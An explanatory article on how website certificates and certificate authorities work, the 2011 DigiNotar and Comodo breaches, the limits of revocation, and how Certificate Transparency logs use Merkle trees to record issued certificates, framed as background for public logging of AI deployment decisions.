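# Certificate authority compromises, Certificate Transparency, and public logging of decisions about AI deployments

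## How website certificates work and who vouches for them

A website certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers use certificates to tell genuine sites from impostors, and they accept certificates issued by a few hundred organisations called certificate authorities (CAs). In 2011 an intruder broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and obtained certificates that browsers accepted for Google and other sites. Engineers responded by creating Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. The system also bears on the newer question of whether outsiders could use a record that nobody can secretly edit to follow decisions that change which AI model a service runs, what the model may do, or for whom.

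### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash for the functions now in use. Someone who keeps only the hash of a document can therefore check years later whether a copy of the document has been changed.

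To sign a document digitally, the signer needs two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to turn the document's hash into a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to forge one. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document, but not who the holder is. Browsers need certificates because, when a server claims to be a bank and sends a public key, the browser cannot tell from the key alone whether the bank or a thief generated it.

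### One connection, from request to encrypted session

When someone visits an online shop whose address begins with "https", the browser and the server perform a handshake under a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security) before any page loads. During the handshake, the server presents its certificate. *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013) lists the certificate's contents as the site's domain name, the dates between which the certificate is valid, the site's public key, and a third party's signature. The browser checks that the domain name matches the address the user asked for and that the certificate is in date, then checks the signature.

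That signature usually leads to the trusted authority in two steps. The authority has a root certificate, and the browser or operating system keeps a copy of it in a list called the root store. The authority uses the root's private key to sign an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate's key signs the certificates of ordinary websites. This lets the authority keep the root key offline most of the time and hand signing power to other organisations. The server sends the whole chain along with its own certificate. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reduces the browser's work on a typical chain to four checks: the chain must end at a trusted root, the root's key must verify the signature on the intermediate, the intermediate's key must verify the signature on the site's certificate, and the certificate must still be in date.

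If every check passes, the server proves that it has the private key matching the public key in the certificate, the two machines agree on a fresh secret, and they use it to encrypt the rest of the conversation. The user sees none of this, and the maker of the browser or operating system has already decided whom to trust on the user's behalf. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026), a study of the European Union's digital identity scheme, explains that ordinary users can't be expected to know which of the many authorities deserve trust, so browser vendors keep a list of vetted ones. Control of that list matters, and the study describes a dispute in which the Internet Society, a non-profit, objected to the assumption that browsers would simply add the authorities that EU rules approve.

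Root stores differ between vendors. In 2013 Durumeric and colleagues compared those of Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and counted 348 root authorities. Only 109 appeared in all three stores, and 125 were trusted only by Microsoft. In practice these differences affected few sites, since 99.4% of the certificates that any browser trusted were trusted by all of them. The stores still differ, however. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a report by the internet company Cloudflare, describes certificates that the Croatian authority Fina issued without permission for one of Cloudflare's addresses. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

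Certificate authorities in a root store must follow the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook written by a forum of authorities and browser makers. They must also undergo a yearly audit and publish the intermediate certificates they sign. Most importantly, they must check that whoever requests a certificate controls the site it is for. Treitz estimates that authorities now issue tens of millions of certificates a day, so a yearly audit can cover little more than an authority's procedures and a sample of its certificates.

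### Any authority could sign for any site

The ordinary chain of signatures does not limit an authority to a region, a sector or its own customers. Durumeric and colleagues give the example of a google.com certificate signed by a German university. If the university controls a trusted signing certificate, a browser treats the google.com certificate as just as valid as one that Google signed for itself.

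Between June 2012 and August 2013, the same researchers scanned the whole public address space of IPv4, the older internet protocol, 110 times and collected 42.4 million distinct certificates. On the day they chose for close analysis, they found 1,832 valid signing certificates held by 683 organisations in 57 countries. More than 80% of these organisations were not in the business of selling certificates. They included museums, libraries, banks and a religious institution. Nearly half had received their signing certificates from the German research network DFN, which offered an intermediate certificate to each of its members. The researchers saw no sign that any DFN member had abused its certificate. However, all but seven of the 1,832 signing certificates could sign for any domain on the internet.

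The certificate standard did provide a remedy called "name constraints", which an authority can write into an intermediate certificate to limit the domains it may sign for. Intel had a certificate restricted to a few of its own domains, and the US State Department had one that could not sign for military addresses. Three of the seven constrained certificates were tests by the authority Comodo. The authority that granted signing power had to add the limit, and site owners, who would have benefited from it, had no say.

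This is why people describe the system as only as strong as its weakest member, and a small calculation gives a feel for it. The figures are invented. Suppose that browsers trust 100 authorities, that each has a 0.5% chance of compromise in any year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that a particular authority gets through the year is 0.995, and the chance that all of them do is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.61. So:

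1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39

There is a 39% chance that at least one of the 100 authorities fails within the year, even though each looks very safe on its own. With 683 authorities of the same quality, the chance would be about 97%. The weakest assumption behind these figures is that authorities fail independently. Authorities share software and attract the same attackers, so real failures tend to cluster. Clustering makes a failure in any given year less likely, but it raises the number of authorities that fail together. Even so, a bank that buys its certificate from the most careful authority is as exposed to the other 99 as a bank that buys from the worst.

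Authorities seem to have needed very little of their power to sign for any name. *CAge* (Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) found that of the 1,207 authorities in its data with that power, about two thirds had signed for sites in at most one top-level domain (the last part of an address, such as .com or .uk), and 787 had never signed for a .com site. The paper proposed that browsers infer from past certificates which top-level domains each authority signs for, and warn users about certificates outside them. To measure the benefit, it counted the existing domains for which each authority could produce an acceptable certificate and added up the counts. The simplest rule cut that total by 75%, and a stricter one, which ignored any top-level domain where an authority had signed for 25 sites or fewer, cut it by 89%. Six months after the first scan, 99.84% of new certificates still fitted the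 simple rule.

The proposal's inferred territories protect against failures at small authorities, but not at big ones, whose normal business already covers most of the web. In data collected a year before the attack, the DigiNotar authority named on the false Google certificate had signed for no .com site, so the rule would have caught that certificate. The rule would not have helped with Comodo, which was also breached in 2011, because the authority that the attacker misused had signed more than 25,000 certificates for .com sites.

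### What an attacker can do with a false certificate

According to Cloudflare's analysis of the Fina case, an attacker who wants to impersonate a website with a false certificate also needs its private key, victims whose software trusts the authority that issued the certificate, and a position from which to intercept their traffic. Internet providers and operators of wireless networks already have such a position. Others can gain one by tampering with the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into numerical addresses, so that requests for the real site go to the attacker's machine.

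An attacker's machine that receives a victim's request has to present a certificate, even if no trusted authority has issued it one for that site. It can send a copy of the site's genuine certificate, which is public, but it can't complete the handshake without the matching private key. If it makes up a certificate, the browser displays a warning because the chain doesn't end at a trusted root.

A false certificate from a trusted authority passes every check, so the browser sets up an encrypted session with the attacker, who decrypts whatever arrives. The attacker can then open a second encrypted session with the real site and pass traffic in both directions, reading or altering it. *Black Tulip* (2012), Fox-IT's report on its DigiNotar investigation, calls this a man-in-the-middle attack and notes that an attacker can also collect passwords with just a copy of the login page, without forwarding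 anything. Email is an especially valuable target because someone who can read a victim's mail can ask other services to reset the victim's password and then read the reset message.

The victim does not notice the interception, and the site may well not notice it either. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest networks on the internet, found no evidence that anyone had misused the Fina certificates, but it admitted that it would probably not see interception between a user and its service. Fina told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

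### Revocation, and what it cannot reach

A certificate authority sometimes has to revoke a certificate before it expires, because a thief has stolen the private key or because the authority should never have issued the certificate. The authority has had two ways of telling browsers. It can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of the certificates it has cancelled. Or it can report the status of individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). When a browser receives a certificate, it sends the serial number to a server at the authority, called a responder, which returns the certificate's status.

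OCSP responders had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*, and browsers adapted by not insisting on an answer. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* explains that when the check fails, the client carries on, which engineers call soft-fail. An attacker who already controls the victim's connection can exploit this by blocking the status request, which is no harder than intercepting the rest of the traffic.

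The protocol also leaked browsing activity, because each request showed the authority which site a person at a given internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, gave this as its main reason for switching off its responder in August 2025. The responder handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year, and Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, notes that even an authority that keeps no records of them could be legally compelled to start. Let's Encrypt now publishes only revocation lists.

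Neither method helps with a certificate that the authority does not know about. A revocation list consists of serial numbers, and nobody can add a number without knowing it. With OCSP the browser supplies the number, but the standard did not require the responder to check whether the authority had ever issued such a certificate. When the DigiNotar affair became public, Gervase Markham of Mozilla copied the relevant passage onto a mailing list and commented, "Wow, that sucks" (Markham, 2011, *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*). Under that passage, the answer "good" meant at a minimum that the certificate had not been revoked, but not necessarily that it had ever been issued.

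DigiNotar's responder behaved as the standard allowed. It kept returning "good" for the false Google certificate until the company revoked it, which it could do only after a user posted the certificate's contents on a public forum. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar later reversed the responder's logic so that it treated every serial number missing from the company's records as revoked. This rule is much better, though it depends on the records being complete and on browsers checking with the responder.

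The remaining option is to remove the authority from the root stores, which disables all its certificates, including the legitimate ones and any false ones not yet discovered. Browser makers can do this to a small authority with tolerable disruption. Durumeric and colleagues found one intermediate certificate whose key had signed for 26% of the HTTPS sites in their data. If someone had stolen that key, about a quarter of HTTPS sites would have needed new certificates at once, and browsers would have shown warnings until the sites installed them.

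All of this assumes that somebody has found the false certificate. The site's owner had the most reason to look for it but nowhere to look, because authorities did not usually publish the certificates they issued. Durumeric and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was no published list of website certificates, or even of the organisations able to sign them, and had to scan the internet to compile one. Scanning could not close the gap, because it collects the certificates that servers present to the scanner, and an attacker in the middle presents the false one only to the victims. An owner could ask the authorities directly, but there were hundreds of them, and one with an intruder in its systems might not know the answer. In June 2013 three engineers at Google published an experimental protocol to address this problem. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed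 logging certificates publicly as authorities issue them or as others come across them, so that anyone could audit the authorities.

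## What investigators found at DigiNotar

A group of Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. By 2011 it was selling certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. On 30 August 2011, two days after a user in Iran made a false Google certificate public, DigiNotar hired the Dutch security firm Fox-IT to investigate. Within days the interior ministry took charge of the inquiry. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, gave the first findings on 5 September. Fox-IT later copied the disks of 265 machines, and its final report of August 2012 is the main source on the breach.

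### From the web servers to the signing keys

The intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011 through web servers at its edge, which ran outdated software with publicly known flaws. By the end of June the intruder controlled machines in the office network, and on 1 July reached the segment containing the eight servers that issued certificates. Fox-IT did not determine whether the intruder was one person or several.

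DigiNotar had strong physical security around those servers. Staff had to pass a series of electronic doors, scan a hand and enter a PIN code. The signing keys sat in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases a key unencrypted, and that works only after an employee has inserted a smartcard. The network was less well protected. Nobody could reach the signing servers directly from the internet, but the firewall allowed many exceptions between segments, and the intruder relayed connections through machines they already controlled. All the signing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator account gave access to all of them. According to Prins, the password was weak enough for an attacker to find by trying combinations.

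The intruder still needed the signing keys to be active, and many of them apparently always were. Software on six of the eight servers was automatically producing signed revocation lists, which required active keys. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had inserted or removed the smartcards that activated the keys. The company said one card, for an authority serving retail payments, had stayed in a vault throughout, and that was the only authority Fox-IT could clear.

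After a week of failed attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July, valid for every site under google.com, and had issued 283 by midnight. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, for a total of 531 in the logs. They named Facebook, Skype, Twitter, Yahoo, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and the British and Israeli foreign intelligence services. Another 187 imitated the names of other certificate authorities, but none of the ones investigators recovered could sign further certificates.

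DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its order records. The check had not been working, and when staff got it running again on 19 July, it flagged certificates that no customer had ordered. The company revoked 128 certificates that day and 129 more on 21 July. It called in an outside security firm on 25 July and revoked another 75 two days later. On 28 July staff noticed that someone at an Iranian address had checked the status of a false certificate. Even so, by the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident.

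Accounts differ on when the company first knew of the break-in. Computable (2011), a Dutch IT magazine, reported the cabinet's complaint that DigiNotar had kept silent after spotting a break-in attempt on 19 June. The final forensic report dates the discovery to 19 July.

### Logs that the intruder could edit

The three rounds of revocation covered 332 of the 531 certificates, leaving 199. Investigators later found copies of exactly 332 false certificates in DigiNotar's databases, so the company had probably revoked every false certificate its databases still contained. The intruder had deleted records, and the Google certificate used in the attack was among those missing. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT recovered. When DigiNotar needed to revoke the certificate in August, staff could not find it in the management software, so they had to create a second certificate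 with the same serial number and revoke that.

The servers also kept activity logs, but each server stored its log only on its own disk, where the intruder had full administrator rights and could erase entries. Investigators arrived at the figure of 531 from suspicious entries, which might be genuine traces. A log without suspicious entries didn't prove that the intruder had issued no certificates, because the evidence could have been erased.

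The signing software did protect its logs against tampering by signing blocks of entries, and a DigiNotar employee used these signatures to check the files from all eight servers. Two files failed, both from the server for public websites. The rest passed, including those from the server that issued government certificates. But someone, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging on that server shortly after two in the morning on 2 July, and it stayed off for eight hours. The signatures protected only entries that the software had written, so they could not fill this gap.

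Fox-IT also described how the intruder could have left no gap, by backing up the databases and logs, issuing certificates and then restoring the backup. The restored files would have been authentic but out of date, so checking their signatures might not have exposed the change. Investigators could not establish whether this had happened.

Investigators found signs that the logs were incomplete. DigiNotar's certificate software kept lists of serial numbers separately from its main databases, and 236 numbers on those lists matched no certificate in the databases.

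| Server | False certificates in the logs | Of these, no copy found | Serial numbers without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public websites | 446 | 198 | 203 |
| Large clients | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi-driver registration | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Root certificates | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Government and legal signatures | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last three rows are the troubling ones, because those servers' logs contained no false certificates. Software errors or abandoned requests could also have produced unmatched numbers, and investigators ran out of time to settle each case. DigiNotar revoked all the unmatched numbers as a precaution.

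The total of 531 is therefore a minimum. Investigators had identified the false certificates by their conspicuous names, so one issued for an ordinary Dutch company would have looked legitimate. The logs also did not record serial numbers, so they could not be used to revoke the certificates they listed. Fox-IT said the true total could not be verified.

Certificates issued before the break-in were also in doubt. The signing software may have been able to copy an older, genuine certificate, keeping its serial number and dates but substituting the intruder's key. An outsider comparing the two could not have told which one DigiNotar had meant to issue. Investigators concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, whatever its date.

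### How the attack came to light

The first status requests for the false Google certificate that investigators could trace in detail came on 30 July, from an IP address also seen in the break-in. Requests rose sharply on 4 August. Browsers in Iran accepted the certificate for more than three weeks. Then, on 28 August, a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted on a Google support forum a warning that Chrome had shown him.

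Chrome had displayed the warning because Google had built an extra check into the browser for Google's own sites. This technique, called pinning, stores in the browser beforehand which keys or authorities may vouch for a site. The false certificate passed the ordinary checks but failed this one. Google confirmed the next day, in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), that Chrome had detected the certificate and that the people affected were mainly in Iran. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar, and the company revoked the certificate that evening.

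Detection depended on the attacker choosing a site with pins, some victims using Chrome, and one of them reporting a warning. Visitors to a site without pins would have seen no warning. The intruder had made certificates for many other sites, and somebody may have used some of them. DigiNotar's status server received 545 requests about eight other unknown serial numbers and answered "good" each time. Fox-IT thought that these requests came from small attacks or from the attacker's tests, but could not match any of the numbers to a certificate, so nobody knows which sites those certificates named.

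### Counting the victims

Investigators used records from the same status server to estimate how many people the attack reached. The server logged the address behind every OCSP request, and between 30 July and the revocation on 29 August it returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses. Such records also reveal browsing activity, which was one reason Let's Encrypt later ended OCSP.

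The final report gives Iran's share as 95% of addresses in its summary but 95% of requests (634,665 of 665,974) in its detailed analysis. A year earlier, Prins had put it at more than 99% of addresses. The difference matters little because a sample of the foreign addresses consisted mostly of proxies, virtual private networks and Tor exit points, which people use to route their traffic through another country. The Iranian requests came through many internet providers, and the number of addresses was still growing when DigiNotar revoked the certificate.

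The number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of people. A family or office sharing one address counts once, while a customer whose provider assigns a new address every day could count more than twenty times over the period. Old software such as Internet Explorer 6 did not send OCSP requests, so its users do not appear at all. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's network security agency, adds that attackers could have blocked or faked the requests. Some of these errors make the count too high and others make it too low, and we cannot tell from the data which effect was larger. The figure of "about 300,000 users" in the final report's opening summary is therefore a guess at the scale.

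The count also doesn't show whether the attacker read a victim's traffic on its way to Google or only collected a password. Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely forged domain name system answers, because requests came in sudden peaks and also arrived through foreign proxies, but it could not be certain without knowing Iran's networks. The attacker could also have captured login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Prins therefore advised everyone in Iran to at least log out of Google, and preferably to change their passwords. ENISA noted that a security researcher, Mikko Hypponen, had argued in the press that activists died because DigiNotar reported the attack late, but ENISA offered no evidence for this.

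### Removal, takeover and bankruptcy

DigiNotar found false certificates on 19 July, and outsiders learned of the breach 41 days later. The mass interception began between those dates, on 4 August. ENISA judged that immediate reporting would have limited the damage considerably. This is plausible, though a July report would have listed only the certificates that DigiNotar could see, which did not include the one used against Iranians. It would still have listed other false Google certificates, which would have given Google reason to look harder at DigiNotar.

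Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for permanently removing DigiNotar from Firefox's root store: the company had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Some of the certificates named Mozilla's own site for browser add-ons. Removing the root was not enough, because DigiNotar's certificates would still have a route to a trusted root if another authority had signed them too. In a security advisory of 6 September, Mozilla (2011) therefore marked DigiNotar's root and several intermediate certificates as explicitly untrusted.

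The Dutch government at first asked for an exception for the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's own root, because its emergency team believed that the intruder had not touched that part of the business. Mozilla agreed. Then investigators found that the intruder had reached the server behind those certificates, and the government withdrew its assurance. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced this at an emergency press conference in the middle of the night (van der Meulen, 2013, *DigiNotar*). The state took over running DigiNotar on 3 September, and Donner told citizens not to log in to government sites until the sites had new certificates, according to Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad*.

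The vehicle register, the property register and the service citizens used to prove their identity online all relied on government certificates, so officials could not simply revoke them. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. The tax administration kept using some of its certificates after November, with additional safeguards. Investigators could not shut down two of DigiNotar's systems even to copy their disks. According to the justice inspectorate, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the affair occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review for the government, found that officials did not know clearly how many such certificates were in use, or of what kind.

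On 14 September, the telecoms regulator OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of legally binding signatures. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### The audits

DigiNotar had the approvals that root stores and regulators ask for. According to ENISA, an independent auditor checked it every year against the European standard for certificate authorities, and DigiNotar's website displayed a report confirming its compliance until shortly before ENISA wrote. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) had also reported on it under the WebTrust criteria for "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter identity checks. The firm warned that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected" and that later changes could make its conclusions out of date.

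Prins found public web servers without security updates, no antivirus software on the servers he examined, and no secure central log of network activity. The most critical machines contained malicious programs that ordinary antivirus software would normally have caught. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, pointed out that a page Turkish hackers had left on DigiNotar's website in May 2009 was still there in late August 2011. If the yearly audits ran on schedule, at least two took place while the page was publicly visible.

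A possible explanation is that the auditors looked mainly at design and procedure. Fox-IT judged that the layout of DigiNotar's network zones followed best practice, and weaknesses such as the firewall exceptions would not appear on a network diagram. Public evidence doesn't show which machines the auditors inspected. *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, the regulator OPTA's ruling on an objection to the deregistration, records that OPTA demanded both the latest PricewaterhouseCoopers report and the draft forensic report on 31 August, then used the forensic findings to determine whether DigiNotar had broken the rules.

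### The Comodo breach of March 2011

Five months earlier, an intruder had obtained false certificates through Comodo, a far larger authority, but browser makers continued to trust Comodo. Mozilla explained that Comodo had detected the certificates, contained the problem and reported it immediately, so Mozilla could block them individually. Mozilla could not do the same with DigiNotar because there was no complete list of its false certificates.

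Comodo's size may also explain why it survived. ENISA put Comodo's share of the world market for website certificates at roughly a quarter, and suggested that authorities of that size might be "too large to fail", since removing one would break sites everywhere. Comodo was both more open than DigiNotar and much bigger, so comparing the two can't show which difference saved it. A small authority that reported a breach at once, or a large one that hid its breach, would be a better test.

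The same intruder may have breached both Comodo and DigiNotar. On a DigiNotar server, Prins found a script containing a Persian phrase that also appeared in the Comodo breach. Someone calling himself Comodohacker claimed responsibility. De Tomas Colatin reports in *DigiNotar (2011)* that Comodohacker presented the attack as revenge on the Dutch government for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. He also published a program signed with the key of the false Google certificate. This shows that he had access to the key, but not that he broke in himself or carried out the interception in Iran. Several traces in DigiNotar's systems led to Iranian addresses, which investigators gave to the police. Nobody had been charged by 2013.

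### What a single case can establish

The investigation had gaps. Fox-IT had limited time, and at the ministry's request it excluded the backup tapes, about 40 workstations and all but one of the machines at the company's second site. It never established exactly how the intruder reached the network segment with the signing servers. It concluded that all eight of those servers were compromised, but its list of machines with identified traces, which it described as incomplete, includes only six of them. Much of its evidence came from disks that the intruder could have altered.

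Those gaps hardly affect the most important findings. The DigiNotar case proves that an authority can pass its audits and still lose control of its signing keys, and that it may then be impossible to tell from its own records what it has signed. One case is not enough to estimate how common such intrusions were. Some of the hundreds of other authorities that browsers trusted in 2011 may have suffered similar ones and never noticed, or noticed and kept quiet, as DigiNotar did for six weeks.

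The way this breach surfaced suggests that the known cases are not typical. The intruder issued hundreds of certificates, gave many of them boastful or absurd names, and used one on a huge scale against Google, which also made the browser that flagged it. A more careful intruder could have chosen a site without pins, issued a single certificate under an ordinary name, and deleted its record before the daily check ran. DigiNotar's staff and the investigators would then have had little to find, because both depended on records that the intruder could change.

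## How a public certificate log works

Pinning exposed the false Google certificate in 2011 because Google had built its keys into its own browser. Few other sites had that protection, and over the next few years engineers proposed several ways to protect everyone. The Google engineers who designed Certificate Transparency judged these proposals against a set of requirements. Sites and authorities had to be able to adopt the remedy gradually, and small sites had to be able to use it as easily as large ones. It could not require browsers to contact an extra server before loading a page, because that would slow every visit and sometimes fail. It also should not create a new organisation that everyone had to trust, or require users to interpret technical warnings.

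### Pins, notaries and keys in the domain name system

The most direct proposal was to let every site publish pins stating which keys or authorities were valid for it. Browsers would reject anything else until the pin expired. If a site loses its private key, it can't simply announce a new pin, because an attacker could do the same, so anyone whose browser remembers the old pin is locked out until that pin expires. This can keep a site offline for months if its pins last that long, and shortening them to a few days leaves little protection. Google could change the pins built into Chrome when an owner asked, but it could not do this for millions of sites, and those sites would all have had to trust Google.

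Two projects, Perspectives and Convergence, relied on notaries, which are servers that regularly scan the web from several places and record the certificates they receive. A browser that meets an unfamiliar certificate can check whether the notaries have received it too. This would help against interception in a single country, since notaries elsewhere would still receive the genuine certificate. But a notary can't distinguish a site that has just renewed its certificate from a site under attack, and an attacker who uses a false certificate widely enough can make it look normal. The browser also has to contact the notary during the visit and trust its answer. Google ran a catalogue of this kind for a while and dropped it after starting work on Certificate Transparency.

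Other engineers wanted site owners to publish information about their certificates in the domain name system. In a scheme called DANE, the owner's domain records state which certificate or authority is correct, and browsers check certificates against them. In another, called CAA, the records name the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain, and authorities check them before issuing. CAA can prevent honest mistakes, but an intruder who controls an authority will skip the check. DANE does not have that weakness, but it depends on DNSSEC, a system for signing domain records that few domains used. In experiments, at least 4% of clients could not fetch the signed records, often because a router or Wi-Fi login page interfered. Certificate Transparency's designers also thought that the companies managing domain names had a worse security record than certificate authorities.

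These objections came from people promoting a rival design, which did not fully meet the requirement about trust. They argued that nobody would need to trust a log, since anyone could check it. But eight years after the first protocol, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) conceded in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a misbehaving log could show different contents to different readers, and that for now each log had to be treated as a trusted third party. The stronger arguments for logs were practical, since site owners did not have to change anything and browsers did not need an extra connection.

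### From the request to the owner's objection

When an online shop asks a certificate authority for a new certificate, the authority first checks that the shop controls its domain. It then prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker, called the poison extension, that makes every browser reject it.

The authority needs this extra step because the finished certificate will contain the logs' receipts, so the authority must get them first. A dishonest authority might claim that it had only drafted a false certificate and never issued it. Laurie and colleagues closed that loophole by treating a wrongly signed precertificate as equivalent to a wrongly issued certificate.

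The authority sends the precertificate and the chain of certificates above it to two or more logs run by different organisations. Each log checks that the chain leads to a root on the log's published list. This keeps out spam, because anyone can generate unlimited self-signed certificates. It also makes the responsible authority identifiable, because the log has to store the whole chain. The log does not check whether the shop asked for the certificate.

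Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate within a set time. The SCT identifies the log and gives the time to the millisecond, and its signature covers the time and the contents of the certificate. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the shop, which installs it like any other certificate. The shop's owner doesn't need to know that the logs exist.

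When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the certificate chain as usual. It then removes the SCTs from its copy of the certificate to recover what the logs signed, and verifies each signature with that log's public key, which it already has. The browser doesn't contact a log, so the check adds almost no time.

Meanwhile, each log adds the new entry to its permanent record. Monitors download the new entries and search them for the domain names they watch. If the shop subscribes to a monitor, it receives a message about the certificate. The shop would ignore this message because it ordered the certificate. If it had not, it could ask the authority to revoke the certificate, and complain to the browser makers if the authority refused.

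The designers first wanted the certificate to carry proof that it was already in the log, which would have been much stronger than a promise to add it. But a reliable log runs on machines in several places, and they must agree on the order of entries before anyone can produce the proof. This is usually quick, but it could take hours or days during an outage, and authorities refused to make customers wait. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, a post on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, considers a log that updates once a day. A customer would wait twelve hours on average and a full day at worst, which would be an emergency for a site whose old certificate had already expired. Signing the promise, called an SCT, takes less than a millisecond. The log must still store the certificate safely before it answers, because it cannot add a certificate it has lost.

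The maximum merge delay is the longest time a log may take to add an entry. Monitors benefit from a short delay, but log operators need enough time to repair a fault. Apple limits the delay to 24 hours for logs that follow the 2013 protocol, and to one minute for logs that use a newer interface called static-ct-api. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* has let operators submit logs of the newer type since April 2025, with the same one-minute limit. Some operators are switching completely to the newer type. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025).

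A server can also send SCTs separately during the handshake, which lets a site owner log a certificate without the authority's help, but few servers support this. Until recently, a server could also pass on SCTs inside a signed OCSP response from the authority. *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced that Chrome would stop counting these SCTs from version 148 in May 2026, because they appeared in well under one in ten million handshakes.

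### The tree of hashes

If a log were only a long list on a website, its operator could quietly edit it, and readers would have to download the whole list again to notice. The 2013 protocol avoids this with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to every entry beneath it. The hash function is SHA-256, which always produces 32 bytes. The tree uses it in two ways, once for the entries and once for pairs of hashes:

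leaf(d) = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d)

node(l, r) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ l ‖ r)

Here d is a log entry, l and r are the two hashes directly below a node, and ‖ means joining end to end. The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaf hashes from the hashes of higher nodes. Without them, someone could join two neighbouring leaf hashes and pass off the resulting 64 bytes as an entry. A log of eight certificates would then have the same top value as a log of four meaningless entries.

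In a log with eight entries, the leaf hashes are L1 to L8. Hashing them in pairs gives four nodes, hashing those in pairs gives two, and hashing those two together gives the top value, T8. In the diagram, node N34 covers entries 3 and 4, and node N58 covers entries 5 to 8.

```
                    T8
             /             \
         N14                 N58
        /    \              /    \
     N12      N34        N56      N78
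     /  \     /  \       /  \     /  \
    L1  L2   L3  L4     L5  L6   L7  L8
```

Changing any certificate changes its leaf hash and every node above it, up to T8. The tree can hold any number of entries because the list is split at the largest power of two smaller than its length, so seven entries divide into four and three. Whenever a log adds entries, it should sign the new top value together with the number of entries and the time. The result is called a signed tree head, and once a log has issued one, its operator can't plausibly deny what the log contained at that time.

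### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose that a reader has the third certificate and the signed top value T8, and wants to know whether the certificate is really in the log. The reader can compute L3 directly from the log entry for the certificate. The log then supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes, L4, N12 and N58, and the reader works up the tree:

N34 = node(L3, L4)

N14 = node(N12, N34)

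T8 = node(N14, N58)

If the last result equals the top value the log signed, the certificate is in the log. To fake the proof for a missing certificate, the log would have to find other hashes that produce the same top value, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

The order of each pair matters because node(L3, L4) and node(L4, L3) give different results. The entry's position determines the order. Counting from zero, the third entry has position 2, which is 010 in binary. Read from right to left, each 0 means the supplied hash goes on the right and each 1 means it goes on the left. So L4 goes on the right, N12 on the left and N58 on the right, as in the calculation above. This method works for a full tree like this one, and the 2021 revision gives a version for trees of any size.

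Doubling the number of entries adds only one more level to the tree, and so only one more hash to the proof. Thirty levels are enough for 2^30 entries, or 1,073,741,824. A proof for a log of about a billion certificates therefore needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each:

30 × 32 = 960 bytes

Recomputing the top value from scratch would require 32 gigabytes of leaf hashes, not counting the certificates.

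### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof says nothing about whether the log has removed or changed other entries since the reader last looked. For that, the reader needs a consistency proof. Suppose that the log had four entries yesterday and the reader kept its signed top value, T4. Today it has eight entries and a new top value, T8. The log needs to send only one hash, N58, and the reader checks that:

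node(T4, N58) = T8

This works because yesterday's whole tree is now the left half of today's, so T4 is the same value as N14 in the diagram. If the log had altered the second certificate overnight, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and there is no known way to find a value for the right half that would make the equation hold.

The proof is longer when the old log's size is not a power of two. The example that Laurie and colleagues give is a log that grows from three entries to seven, which takes four hashes: L3, L4, N12 and N57, the last covering entries 5 to 7. The reader makes two calculations:

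old top value = node(N12, L3)

new top value = node(node(N12, node(L3, L4)), N57)

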